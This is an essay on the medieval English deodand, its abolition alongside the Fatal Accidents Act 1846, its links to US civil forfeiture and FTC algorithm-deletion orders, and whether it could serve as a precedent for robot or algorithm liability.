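# The deodand as a precedent for holding robots legally liable

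## How the deodand worked in medieval England

The deodand was a rule of English law under which an animal or object that caused a person's death was forfeit to the Crown, usually as a payment by its owner. The name comes from the Latin *deo dandum*, "to be given to God". Coroners' juries applied the rule from the Middle Ages until Parliament abolished it in 1846, and some writers on robots and AI now cite it as a precedent for holding robots liable. Does the deodand show that English law once held things liable, and could the law hold an autonomous machine liable when it kills someone?

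Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or bear another penalty for it. It normally falls on a legal person, meaning one that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name, such as a human or a company. Horses and carts are not legal persons but chattels, or movable property. In an action in rem (Latin for "against the thing"), however, a claimant sues a piece of property instead of its owner, and the court settles people's claims to that property. Courts have long heard such actions against ships. Naming a thing as the defendant therefore does not imply that it has duties of its own. The deodand's value as a precedent for robot liability depends largely on whether it involved anything more than this.

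### From the death to the payment

In London, according to Reginald Sharpe (1913), in *Calendar of Coroners Rolls of the City of London*, the procedure began when someone told the coroner (the Crown's officer for investigating deaths) and the sheriffs that a person had died a death that was not "rightful". The officers went to the place and summoned a jury from the city ward where the body lay and, usually, from three or more nearby wards. Juries had 12 to 50 members, averaging about 30. The jurors reported how the person had died, and the officers viewed the body to see whether it matched the report. If the death was an accident, the jurors also named the thing that had caused it and estimated its value.

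After the jurors valued the object, the owner usually seems to have paid that sum and kept it. Sara Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, points out that royal officials found it easier to collect money than to take the object. If the owner could not pay, the township had to. But Edward Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, warns that historians' sources conflict over whether the owner could choose between paying and giving up the object, and the coroners' rolls seldom record what became of the object or the money. In one London case, a drunk man named William Bonefaunt fell from the top of a stair. The jury valued the stair at sixpence (a fortieth of a pound), and one of the sheriffs became answerable for the sum.

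The money was supposed to go to the king, whose almoner, the clergyman in charge of royal charity, would spend it on alms, but kings had granted the right to collect deodands to many local lords and churches, who had a financial incentive to use it. In 1313 a servant named Simon Basil drowned while travelling by night with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt. The bishop of Ely's bailiffs declared the coins a deodand, and the bishop kept them. Butler thinks the finding was plainly false because the money had not made Basil lose his footing. A commenter on the essay objects that £50 in silver would have weighed about fifty pounds, more than enough to drown a man. The master petitioned, and the king had the bishop return the money but promised the bishop compensation.

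The rule entitled the victim's family to nothing, although families sometimes received the money. *The Work of the Wiltshire Coroner 1194*, from Wiltshire and Swindon History Centre, describes royal judges choosing between forfeiture to the Crown and a payment to the family. Kirton-Darling stresses that such a payment was a favour, which the family had no means of insisting on.

The owner did not have to be at fault. Oliver Wendell Holmes's lecture *Early Forms of Liability*, which opens *The Common Law* (1881), quotes an English lawbook of about 1530 on a man who kills another with a borrowed or stolen sword. The sword is forfeit, "and yet no default is in the owner". Likewise, if a horse struck a man and changed owners before he died, the new owner lost the horse. Lawyers now call liability that does not depend on fault strict liability. An owner who wanted to plead innocence had to ask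 for mercy, as Robert Gerodonis did in 1299 after a servant fell from his horse and drowned in the Thames. Gerodonis blamed the servant for taking the horse into water that was too deep, and the king ordered the sheriff to return the horse as a "special favor".

### Motion, and what juries did with it

No medieval statute defined a deodand. The only rule found in both the legal treatises and the inquests was that things that caused death while moving were forfeit. In Sharpe's fuller version, if the thing was moving, everything connected with it that contributed to the death was forfeit, but if it was standing still, only the part that immediately caused the death was. The jury's description of what had moved could therefore decide whether a family kept its livelihood, since the owner of a moving cart could lose the cart, the horses and even the load, while the owner of a stationary one might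 lose much less.

In 1377, a fulling mill (a mill for pounding woollen cloth) at Stoke Goldington in Buckinghamshire killed William Wanter. The jurors forfeited only the part that had been moving, which they valued at 3 shillings, rather than the whole mill. Butler says this left the miller with a stiff fine instead of ruining him.

That verdict fits the rule, but one from 1386 is harder to explain. Maynard Fanyeheline, a ten-year-old German boy, had an epileptic seizure aboard the *Mary Stantem* in the port of Boston, in Lincolnshire. He fell onto the rocks beside the ship, smashed his head, and died two days later. The ship was at risk of forfeiture because, according to the old lawbooks that Holmes cites, when a man falls from a ship and drowns, the law must treat the ship's motion as the cause. The jurors instead blamed the rocks, which they valued at 4d. Even motionless rocks can count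 as the immediate cause of death on Sharpe's version of the rule, but it is hard to believe that the jurors chose them by reasoning about causation rather than by considering what the ship was worth.

The third inquest suggests the opposite. In 1336 a drunken seaman, Elias Ide, climbed the mast of the *Seinte Marie Cogge* by a rope, slipped on the way down and fell to his death. The jurors' finding that only the rope had been moving seems lenient, but they valued the rope at 10s., more than enough to buy a decent cow. Butler wonders whether they meant to punish the shipmaster for failing to control the crew. That is a guess, but some such motive seems likelier than the rope really being worth that much. Butler also suspects that the whole ship was eventually forfeited to the City of London, since the City supplied it for the king's war against France the following year. This theory is much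 weaker, because the ship then belonged to a former sheriff and nothing in the story shows how he acquired it.

Jurors thus freely spared or burdened owners through their choice of object and the price they set on it. When a cart ran over a child, some juries found that only the wheels had been moving. In 1378 a shipman named Thomas Ballard was standing on a manure heap on Billingsgate wharf, trying to untie a boat, when the heap gave way and he drowned. The jury found that the boat had not moved, blamed the bottom of the heap, and valued the heap at nothing.

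Juries could be just as inventive against an owner. In 1272 William le Cupere, who was working on Cauldwell church in Bedford, climbed into the belfry after two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury made a deodand of the ladder he had climbed, valued at 6d., although he was no longer on it when he fell. According to the record, the local prior also had to pay a fine for taking the ladder without a warrant. Kirton-Darling reads the verdict as something like an informal safety penalty on the prior, but concedes that the record contains no explicit link. The practice continued after the Middle Ages. In *Crown and Community*, a study of coroners between 1580 and 1630, Danielle Murray (2013) describes juries reporting and valuing deodands for the deaths of young children even though nothing was due under the lawbooks of the day, perhaps to rebuke careless owners.

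Officially, the inquiry was about the animal or object that had caused the death, and the owner's fault was irrelevant. But the verdicts make most sense if the jurors were thinking about the owner throughout.

### The ship-owners complain

Shipowners had the most to lose, and they complained repeatedly through the House of Commons. In October 1377 the Commons told the king that forfeitures had ruined many of his subjects, who could no longer afford to build or repair ships, and asked him to abolish the custom for ships. The king replied that he would gladly help anyone who pleaded an individual case, "saving always his regality", meaning that he would keep his right to the forfeitures.

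In November 1381 the Commons tried again, warning that the deodand made men reluctant to build new vessels and that "if it endure it will destroy the fleet forever". A petition from the same month concerned foreign merchants, who knew of no such custom at home and had begun to hesitate to trade in England. By 1399 the complaint was about the flat-bottomed boats that carried goods along the Thames. The petitioners said that so many of these had been forfeited after a cable, rope or mast broke that nobody dared to build them, which had made food more expensive in London. Butler reports that this time the Crown did not reply.

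Petitioners tend to exaggerate, and the fleet survived. Individual appeals could also succeed. In 1383 Parliament heard the case of the *Fredeland*, a ship of the Hanseatic League (a network of north German trading towns). The ship had been lying at anchor off Great Yarmouth when some men in a boat ran onto its cable in the dark and drowned. Officials had seized the ship and everything in it, but Parliament released it.

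In Butler's account, the petitioners argued about livelihoods, shipbuilding and the price of food. They did not argue that a ship cannot be guilty of anything, which would have been the obvious reply if anyone had claimed that it could.

### Why take the thing at all?

The deodand is related to an older rule in Roman law, now called noxal surrender, under which an owner could end liability for harm done by an animal or slave by handing it over to the victim. The rule goes back at least to the Twelve Tables, the Roman code of 451 BC. England had something similar before the Norman Conquest. Under King Alfred's laws, if a tree killed a man while he and others were felling timber together, his kin were to have the tree, provided they took it away within thirty days. As late as 1333, an English judge said that if my dog kills your sheep and I promptly offer you the dog, you can recover nothing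 more from me.

Unlike the deodand, noxal surrender compensated the victim or the victim's family and capped the owner's loss at the value of the animal or slave. Money from a deodand went to the Crown rather than the family. The family also had no negligence claim for the payment to settle, because at common law such a claim died with the victim.

Jacob Finkelstein, a historian of the ancient Near East, denied that the surrender was compensation in the proper sense. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Deodand* (2013), he calls it a ransom that the owner paid to stop the injured side from taking matters further. Holmes argued that the cap was a by-product. In his account, the victim's side wanted the offending animal or slave, and money came in later as what an owner paid for failing to hand it over. Roman jurists only later explained the surrender as a limit on what an owner could fairly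 lose.

Holmes used this history to give the best-known explanation of the deodand, that early law treated the thing itself as guilty. People wanted revenge on whatever had hurt them, and they sued the owner only to get at it. That is why Roman plaintiffs sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, not at the time of the harm, and why an owner stopped being liable for a wild animal once it escaped. Holmes thought this also explained why motion mattered, since a moving thing seems alive. In England the king took the place of the avenging family, and the Church was supposed to receive the proceeds.

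Holmes found the same idea in actions in rem against ships. If a leased ship causes a collision through the fault of the lessee's crew, the owner, who had no control over the ship, is not personally liable. A court can still seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court defended a forfeiture of this sort as a proceeding against the vessel "for an offence committed by the vessel". But Holmes wrote that saying the ship has to pay is a dramatic way of saying that somebody's property will go to pay for a wrong that somebody else committed. Holmes can be cited for the claim that the law once treated things as guilty, but he thought this treatment was a confusion.

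Holmes's own evidence also raises a difficulty. In old Scottish lawbooks, forfeiture did depend on the guilt of the thing, and the rule was different from the English one. A wild horse that carried its rider into the water was forfeit, but a tame horse that the rider had foolishly spurred in was not, because it had done no wrong. A mill was not forfeit either if its wheel crushed a man, since "ane dead thing may do na fellony". English juries forfeited mill parts, stairs and ladders with no sign of this scruple. Motion might explain the mill parts, but it does little to explain the stairs.

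Finkelstein challenged the theory on other grounds. Alfred's laws open with a translation of chapters of Exodus that include the command to stone an ox that gores someone to death, so even the earliest English evidence comes to us through the Bible. Finkelstein concluded that the deodand merged a biblical tradition with a pre-Christian one. A blog review, *The Ox That Gored, Jacob J. Finkelstein*, says he went further in his book of that name, claiming that apart from the ancient Hebrews, no early society held things or animals legally responsible, and that the practice belongs to Christian Europe. That claim seems too strong, because the Athenians had a court for animals and objects that had killed someone, as both Holmes and Trayce Hockstad (2023), in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*, relate. The review also notes that the historian Esther Cohen thought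 Finkelstein's idea of a trial too narrow.

The religious explanation takes the deodand's name literally. Medieval Christians dreaded sudden death because a person could die in a state of sin. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist whom Hockstad quotes, supposed that the deodand began as an expiation for the souls of people who died this way, and that the proceeds should have gone to the Church. Some evidence supports this view, since royal letters regularly call deodands "the king's alms" and the Crown gave some of them to religious houses, including a cart with four horses that went to the Dominican friars of London in 1281. But the theory mainly explains where the money was supposed to go, and doesn't explain why the amount depended on the price of a cart or on whether the cart was moving.

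That same cart was carrying wool and cheese, and the friars got those too, though they seem unlikely to have caused the death. Butler argues that seizures like this one show the deodand was often just a way to raise money, and the Crown's answers to the ship-owners support this view. Revenue is a good explanation of why kings kept the rule, but a poor one of how it began if it came from a custom that gave the object to the dead man's kin. The legal historian Teresa Sutton, whom Kirton-Darling quotes, thinks it "quite possible" that the deodand started as compensation and only gradually turned into pure forfeiture.

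Perhaps there was never one reason. Anna Pervukhin, whose study Kirton-Darling follows on this point, argues that juries made the law of deodands case by case and that jurists then tried to derive principles from their verdicts. One of those principles exempted things at rest when the victim was under fourteen. Pervukhin traces it to the jurist William Staunford, who seems to have inferred it from old coroners' rolls without firm judicial authority. The pattern in the rolls probably arose because jurors did not want to fine the parents. Most young children who died in accidents died at home, where the deodand would have been their parents' property.

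## Railway deaths and the abolition of the deodand in 1846

On the traditional account, the deodand faded between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries and came back with the railways. Kirton-Darling doubts that it ever went away. Sutton found valuable deodands in eighteenth-century Yorkshire, and Pervukhin suspects that juries went on declaring them after officials had stopped paying attention. Many were still small in the 1840s. When John Nelson's fowling gun exploded and killed him at Maryport in 1843, the jury put a deodand of ten shillings (half a pound) on it. Railway deodands of the same period could reach £2,000, according to Crimes of the Centuries' *Deodands* (2020).

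Some jurors openly used the deodand against a new kind of machine. A man named Wadeson died after the steam-carriage he was guiding, owned by Sir George Cayley, ran into a silversmith's shop in London. The Spectator reported that the jury returned a verdict of accidental death and imposed a £10 deodand on the carriage to show that it thought such vehicles too dangerous for common roads. The jury was judging a type of vehicle and the people who put it on the road, and its opinion did not depend on this particular carriage being guilty.

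### Why juries fined the railways

A passenger who lost a leg through a railway company's negligence could sue the company, but if he died, his relatives could not sue for the loss of his support. A crash near Haywards Heath in October 1841 injured a Dr Carpue and killed his servants. Carpue sued the Brighton railway company and won, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020), but the servants' families could not have brought such a case. Lord Campbell, the lawyer and peer who led the campaign to change the law, joked about this difference in a May 1846 debate recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He said a railway company would be very sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg but would not care "one farthing" if it killed him.

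The deodand was the only financial penalty that a jury could impose on the spot. In late 1840 Joseph Simpson, an engine driver on the London and Birmingham Railway, ran past a red light near Harrow and hit an engine standing on the line. Simpson and another man, William Dawson, died. Simpson's stoker testified that he and Simpson had once knocked down a signal board and driven over it. The jury found Simpson guilty of murdering Dawson and put a deodand of £2,000 on two engines and their tenders (fuel wagons). But the foreman's statement, as The Spectator printed it, criticised the directors for keeping a reckless driver and for giving printed instructions to men who could not read. An agent of the local lord of the manor had come to the inquest to claim the money.

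The coroner at Harrow was Thomas Wakley, a medical reformer and MP. In July 1846 he told the Commons about a £2,000 deodand on the same railway, almost certainly this one. Because he expected a challenge, he had the Attorney General revise the jury's written finding and then took it to a leading barrister, who said that "it would hold water". According to Hansard, the Court of Queen's Bench still treated it as "almost worse than waste paper".

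Part of the difficulty, as Campbell had explained in February 1845, was that deodands applied only to accidents. A death caused by gross negligence was manslaughter, which fell outside the law of deodands. Yet juries were imposing nothing on blameless owners and large sums on careless ones. The more clearly a jury recorded a company's fault, the more easily the company's lawyers could have the deodand quashed. The Harrow jury had combined its deodand with a murder verdict, which may be why the deodand was quashed despite careful drafting, though Wakley did not give the court's reasons.

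In Hansard's report of the same speech, Campbell objects that jurors at an inquest were in an "inflamed state" and that the company was not on trial before them. He also said that the Queen's Bench had almost always quashed such findings for ten years. Kirton-Darling notes, however, that some owners' appeals failed.

### Sonning Cutting

Early on 24 December 1841 a Great Western Railway goods train left London for Bristol with nearly forty passengers, many of them stonemasons going home for Christmas. After heavy rain, part of the bank had slipped onto the track in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The engine, the *Hecla*, ran into the earth and left the rails. The passenger carriages were directly behind the engine and tender, and the loaded goods wagons crushed them from the rear. The next day The Spectator reported eight deaths. A ninth person died in hospital six days later.

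The jury at the first inquest put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. It attached "great blame" to the company for placing the passengers so near the engine, and thought it should have kept a better watch on the cutting. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the railway's engineer, argued that the front was the safest place because trains sometimes ran into others from behind. A second jury, which considered the ninth death, added a deodand of £100 on the same engine and train.

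The first deodand comes to £125 for each of the eight deaths then before the jury. The two together come to £1,100, or about £122 for each of the nine. Neither sum was probably the value of the train, since the same wreck would not have been worth £1,000 at one inquest and £100 at the next. Perhaps the jurors valued each life at a little over £100. *The Times* did report that friends of the dead would receive £100 apiece. But the Harrow deodand came to £1,000 per death, about eight times as much, and one of the two dead men there was the driver whom the jury called a murderer. The jurors' anger at the company explains the difference better than a fixed value per life does, although two accidents are limited evidence.

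Neither deodand was paid, because a government inspector cleared the company of blame and the court quashed both on technicalities. Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor, had already written to *The Times* to say that the money might never be his to give away. Sutton found no payment to Palmer in the railway's accounts, though the company paid hospital bills for the injured. Two months after the crash, William Ewart, an MP, asked whether the government would do anything about families who could claim nothing when a railway killed someone. According to Hansard's brief report, the Attorney General replied that he was not aware of any such intention.

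### The two Acts of August 1846

Campbell brought in a bill to abolish deodands in February 1845, and Lord Lyttelton had a separate bill to let bereaved families sue. Campbell insisted that the two go together. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that April that deodands were absurd, but that he would hardly venture to abolish them until Parliament had substituted some other check on negligence. Neither bill became law that year, and Campbell took charge of both in 1846. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, supported him. Denman had struck down an £800 deodand in 1842, but he conceded that deodands were the only existing security against reckless killing, which he thought was a strong argument for the compensation bill.

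The Deodands Act received royal assent on 18 August 1846 and abolished deodands from 1 September. The *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* received assent on 26 August. If a "wrongful Act, Neglect, or Default" caused a death and the victim could have sued had he lived, his executor or administrator could now sue for the benefit of his spouse, parents and children. A jury would set the damages and divide them among the family.

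In the final Commons debate, Hansard reports, the government's spokesman complained that payment under the old law depended on "the value of the instrument of injury" and not on the extent of the injury. The new law based payment on what the family had lost. The Attorney General had pointed out that if a crash killed an artisan and a gentleman with £10,000 a year, the company would owe their families very different sums for the same act.

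The new law also required fault. In the final debate, one speaker imagined a carriage wheel coming off and killing someone, even though the company had examined the wheels before the train left. A jury could still impose a deodand in such a case, but the family would get nothing under the Fatal Accidents Act. A Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online complained that relatives had to prove the accident was preventable, and that a niece who depended entirely on her uncle could not claim. Parliament had thus replaced a form of strict liability with a right to compensation that depended on fault.

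Butler calls the deodand's history "a capitalist's success story", in which railway interests pushed abolition through because they were tired of juries confiscating their trains. Abolition did free the companies from a public form of censure that they had good reason to dislike. But it saved them rather little money, because the courts quashed most of the large deodands anyway. One MP put the Crown's whole income from deodands at £700 or £800 a year.

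The companies also had reason to fear the compensation bill. According to Hansard, Campbell warned that they would resist it in the Commons, where he had heard that one railway could muster eighty votes. In Scotland, where families could already sue, the Lord Advocate had recently advised a railway to settle with a dead man's family for £1,000 for the children and another large sum for the widow. That was more for one death than the first Sonning jury had demanded for eight. Hansard also records that Campbell expected English juries to teach careless companies "a proper lesson" in the same way. If the railways did push for abolition of the deodand, they also got a new liability that could cost them much more.

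It therefore seems more accurate to call the change a better remedy for families, although they too lost something. Families had sometimes benefited informally from deodands. In 1825 the widow of a London hairdresser received the £50 deodand on the coach and horses that had run him over, and in 1833 a jury apparently used the threat of a deodand to make a shipowner support a widow. One opponent of abolition defended deodands as cheap and ready compensation for the poor. This overstated their benefits, since families had no right to the money, but lawsuits were expensive and slow. Kirton-Darling adds that the reform removed the local jury's power to penalise a company at the end of an inquest.

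Both sides in these debates were arguing about how to make the owners careful and who should get their money. Nobody argued that the engine deserved to be punished. Campbell mentioned a theory that ancient law had regarded the instrument of a death as accursed, but he was listing the absurdities of the rule.

### Civil forfeiture in America

In the United States the deodand is best known as a supposed ancestor of civil forfeiture, in which the state takes property because of its link to an offence, without convicting the owner. The leading discussion is in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974). A company had leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico, and the authorities found marijuana on board and seized the yacht, which was worth $19,800. The company knew nothing about the drugs and learned of the forfeiture only when it tried to repossess the yacht for unpaid rent. The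 U.S. Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion recounts the history of the deodand, including Campbell's refusal to abolish it without a substitute. But Brennan traced American forfeiture law to the deodand only partly and indirectly. He wrote that deodands never became part of American common law, and the constitutions of New Hampshire and Vermont forbid them. American forfeiture statutes followed an English practice of forfeiting ships and goods used to break customs laws. Brennan thought this practice was "likely" a merger of the deodand with the separate idea that a wrongdoer could lose the right to own property. In an earlier case about a fishing net, *C. J. Hendry Co. v. Moore* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that America had received actions in rem for forfeiture from English common law, a line of descent that does not depend on the deodand.

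Historians give some support to a link between the deodand and civil forfeiture. Finkelstein discussed deodands and forfeitures together, and Holmes treated the deodand and the seizure of ships as products of the same habit of thought, but this falls short of saying that one came from the other. The deodand seems to be related to civil forfeiture rather than its source, since it required a death, even if nobody had committed an offence, while a customs forfeiture required only an offence.

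The main objection to civil forfeiture is that it punishes innocent owners. In a 1958 case, a mother lost her car because her son had unwittingly given a lift to someone carrying a thirtieth of an ounce of marijuana. Brennan answered that the threat of forfeiture may make owners more careful about whom they lend or lease property to. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, replied that the yacht company's lease had already prohibited unlawful use, and that as far as anyone knew the police had found a single marijuana cigarette. Douglas wanted the government to compensate an owner who was truly blameless, and cited the "great moderation" of deodand juries as an example for the Court. His evidence was an 1845 article. Kirton-Darling points out that its author was praising the old juries in order to criticise the railway juries of the time, so the article may overstate how moderate the old juries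 were.

Writing for the majority, Brennan said that it would be hard to reject the constitutional claim of an owner whose property a thief had used, and suggested that the same might be true of an owner who had done everything reasonable to prevent the offence. In *Austin v. United States* (1993) the Court held that a civil forfeiture can count as punishment, in which case the constitutional ban on excessive fines limits it. But in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) the Court ruled five to four against a wife whose husband had used their jointly owned car with a prostitute, and declined to treat Brennan's remark about careful owners as binding. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that the Constitution protected owners who proved that they had taken "all reasonable steps", but that she had not done so. In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal civil forfeiture cases.

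## Proposals to forfeit an algorithm or charge its owner its value

The deodand was only background history in the American forfeiture cases. In April 2015 Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, proposed bringing it back in a talk at Theorizing the Web, a conference in New York. Tim Maughan covered the talk for New Scientist, and the forum robot.lk reposted his report as *A medieval law could help us bring to book all those responsible*.

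Crawford worried that several unrelated algorithms might interact in a way none of their makers foresaw, putting a person under heavier surveillance or leaving them unable to get credit. It is not clear whom that person could hold responsible. Crawford wanted to stop technology companies from using the complexity of their systems as an excuse, and argued that the deodand was abolished because corporations could shape the law that applied to them.

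Maughan's report does not explain how the revived rule would work. Gizmodo's *Could a Medieval Law Help Govern the Internet?* and TechRadar's *A Medieval law could stop the internet from ruining your life* both took it to mean that the owner of a harmful algorithm would pay the algorithm's value, which both said would be hard to calculate. On this reading, Crawford was proposing a large extension of the old rule, since a deodand required a death and the revived rule would cover harms such as a refused loan.

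The legal website FindLaw doubted that the idea would get far, partly because a harmful algorithm would presumably be worth little once everyone knew it was full of errors. That is true of some algorithms, but an advertising algorithm that harms a few users may keep making money. A more serious problem is that an algorithm's price has little to do with the harm it causes. Cheap code can wrongly cut off thousands of people's credit, while a very valuable model may make one small mistake.

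FindLaw also objected that the deodand sets a penalty, whereas a company that denies responsibility for a harm is disputing whether it is liable at all. The best reply is that the deodand also settled who had to pay, since the owner paid whether or not he was at fault. Under such a rule, a company could not escape liability by showing that nobody could have predicted what its system would do.

Someone would still have to prove what caused the harm. Medieval juries could blame several things at once. William Holmes, in *Why the law should treat algorithms like murderous Greek statues*, mentions a Bedfordshire case in which the jurors blamed the horses, the cart, the harness and the wheat on board. A modern jury could likewise name three algorithms and charge each owner. But the Bedfordshire jurors could see the cart and horses. Tracing a refused loan to three companies' software is much harder,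 and that complexity protects the companies.

William Holmes, a student about to train as a solicitor, argued for the deodand in 2020, after an algorithm used by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, downgraded almost 40% of students' A-level grades. He thought that a public trial of the algorithm would give people a sense of justice, and that compensation would show that the law held someone to account. He claimed that railway deodands had compensated victims and helped the public to trust trains. History gives this claim little support, because the courts quashed most of the large railway deodands and families had no right to the money. Ofqual is a government department, so a traditional deodand would have moved money from one part of the state to another without compensating the students.

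### Algorithmic disgorgement

In *Governing “Things”* (2024), David Wilson suggests that a form of the deodand still exists. Wilson, a lawyer who opposes punishing AI for retribution, thinks regulators have come fairly close to doing so through algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models or algorithms built with wrongly obtained data. He uses the word "deodand" loosely, and his examples include the Hellespont, the strait that King Xerxes of Persia had whipped after a storm destroyed his bridge.

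The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in a case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that the FTC accused the company of harvesting Facebook users' personal information while falsely claiming that it collected nothing that could identify them. The company had used the data to train algorithms that targeted political and commercial advertisements. It had to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part". In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order after the FTC alleged that its weight-loss app had illegally gathered children's information.

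These orders resemble the deodand in some ways. The FTC takes something away without first calculating the harm in money, and the size of the loss does not depend on how blameworthy the owner was. Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must delete the whole model if any of its training data was unlawful. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and under this rule it would have to delete the model if even a tiny portion of them were unlawful. Medieval juries sometimes softened the deodand by sparing most of a cart, and Wilf-Townsend similarly wants courts to soften the FTC's rule by considering how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a milder remedy would do.

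Disgorgement responds to a company's unlawful use of data, whereas the deodand required a death but no wrongdoing. The FTC did not have to show that Cambridge Analytica's algorithms had injured anyone. If they had killed someone but the company had obtained all its data lawfully, the remedy would not have applied. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, defended it by arguing that companies should not profit from data they collect illegally. Her argument justifies acting against the company and does not depend on a model being guilty.

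Deletion is also harsher than the deodand in that a company cannot keep the model by paying its value, as the owner of a deadly cart usually could. A closer parallel is the rule in Exodus that people must stone an ox that kills someone and must not eat its meat.

Another kind of deletion order is closer to the deodand. In 2024 the FTC charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with using a biased face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals, and ordered it to delete the images and any models derived from them. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski describes Christina Lee's argument that such an order works more like a product recall. A recall responds to the danger a product poses in use, and regulators can order one without proving that the maker did anything wrong. But they need a pattern of dangerous defects, because a recall is meant to prevent further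 injuries. A single death was enough for a deodand, even if the thing was no longer dangerous.

Lee also warns that deleting a model can hurt innocent businesses that have built products on it, a version of the innocent-owner objection to civil forfeiture.

In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use one of its main legal powers to make companies hand over past profits. Kaminski suspects that commissioners promoted model deletion partly to replace the tools they were losing. This cannot explain the 2019 order, but it may help explain why the FTC used the remedy more often afterwards. The FTC's position would then resemble that of railway juries, who had no other financial penalty to use.

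The FTC issued further deletion orders in January 2025 against the data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on whether or when such orders were appropriate, although The New York Times had asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporated its articles.

The FTC may now be moving away from the remedy. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. That day Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, described deletions of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

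Clarifai nevertheless told a member of Congress in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and that the settlement included no financial penalty. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains that the FTC cannot fine companies for a first offence of this type. Clarifai was a little like someone who bought a horse before its victim died, because it lost something valuable without being accused of anything. But it deleted the models because of OkCupid's breach of privacy, not because of anything the models had done.

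### What would a robot's owner pay?

In an invented example, a restaurant buys a delivery robot for $5,000, which includes $500 for a copy of the maker's driving software. The maker spent $20 million developing the model behind this software, and 10,000 robots use it. The restaurant's robot mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, then hits and kills her. Suppose a court would award her family $2 million in damages, and a jury would value the model at what it cost to develop.

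| What the jury forfeits | Payment | Compared with damages of $2 million | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wheel that hit her | $50 | 0.0025% | Restaurant |
| The running copy of the software | $500 | 0.025% | Restaurant or maker, depending on the licence |
| The whole robot | $5,000 | 0.25% | Restaurant |
| The whole model | $20 million | 10 times as much | Maker |

For the same death, the most expensive choice would cost 400,000 times as much as the cheapest, and the victim's family would get none of the money.

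The robot is probably the most natural choice, because the whole machine was moving. But if the restaurant expected to pay only $5,000 for a death, it would have no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent one. Damages would give it a reason to spend up to 400 times as much. The state could collect the deodand on top of damages, but another $5,000 would add little to that incentive.

The deodand is much less useful for software. Forfeiting the running copy would achieve almost nothing, because the maker could install an identical one within minutes. Forfeiting the whole model would stop all 10,000 robots, including 9,999 that had not killed anyone. That might be justified, since the others presumably have the same trouble with shadows, but it is the reasoning behind a recall, whereas a medieval jury forfeited only the particular horse that had kicked someone.

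Charging the maker the model's value would also discourage it from spending on safety. If the maker had spent another $10 million making the model safer, and the robot had still killed someone, the maker's payment would have gone up to $30 million.

The choice of object also determines who pays, because the restaurant owns the robot but the maker owns the model. With a cart, the same person usually owned every object that could be chosen. FindLaw's second objection therefore has some force after all, since the deodand makes an owner liable only once somebody has decided which object counts as the deodand.

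A jury could set a deodand of $2 million on the $5,000 robot. Juries in railway cases inflated deodands in much the same way when they were angry with a company. But the valuation would be a pretence, and the jury would be fining the restaurant without having to find that it had done anything wrong.

### Horses and defective products

Ordinary liability law bases damages on the victim's loss, so nobody has to value the robot. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues that courts should compare accidents involving self-driving vehicles with those involving horses. The argument is that horses, like self-driving vehicles, perceive and interpret their surroundings and can act dangerously because they misunderstand them. Other writers have proposed elevators, autopilots and human beings as the model.

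Exodus distinguished an ox that gored someone without warning from one whose owner knew it was in the habit of goring. The common law similarly holds the keeper of a tame animal strictly liable for harm from a dangerous tendency the keeper knew about, but otherwise the victim usually has to prove negligence. If courts treated the robot like a horse, a restaurant that had already seen it drive at people in the dark could owe the family the full $2 million. If the robot had never shown a dangerous tendency, the restaurant would probably owe nothing unless it had been careless.

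The comparison with a horse works less well for the robot's maker. A horse has no manufacturer, and one horse's bad habits are poor evidence about another's. The maker may have records of thousands of identical systems, and might know about the problem with shadows even if the restaurant does not.

Product liability law is a better way to reach the maker. In the United States, a victim can often recover from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. But if the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to a test of fault. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig (2020) asks how liability should work when a robot's actions are almost inherently unforeseeable. Lemley and Casey argue more broadly in *Remedies for Robots* that compensation, punishment and deterrence all become harder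 to achieve when a robot does the harm.

The invented case is fairly easy because a robot that cannot tell a woman from a shadow looks defective. Crawford's case is harder because each algorithm might work as its maker intended and do harm only in combination with the others. A victim might then be unable to prove either a defect or negligence. The deodand is attractive here because it did not require fault, but a legislature could achieve the same thing by making the companies strictly liable for the victim's actual losses. The victim would still have to show that the companies' algorithms caused the harm, but no jury would need to decide what an algorithm was worth.

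## Arguments for punishing robots or making them legal persons

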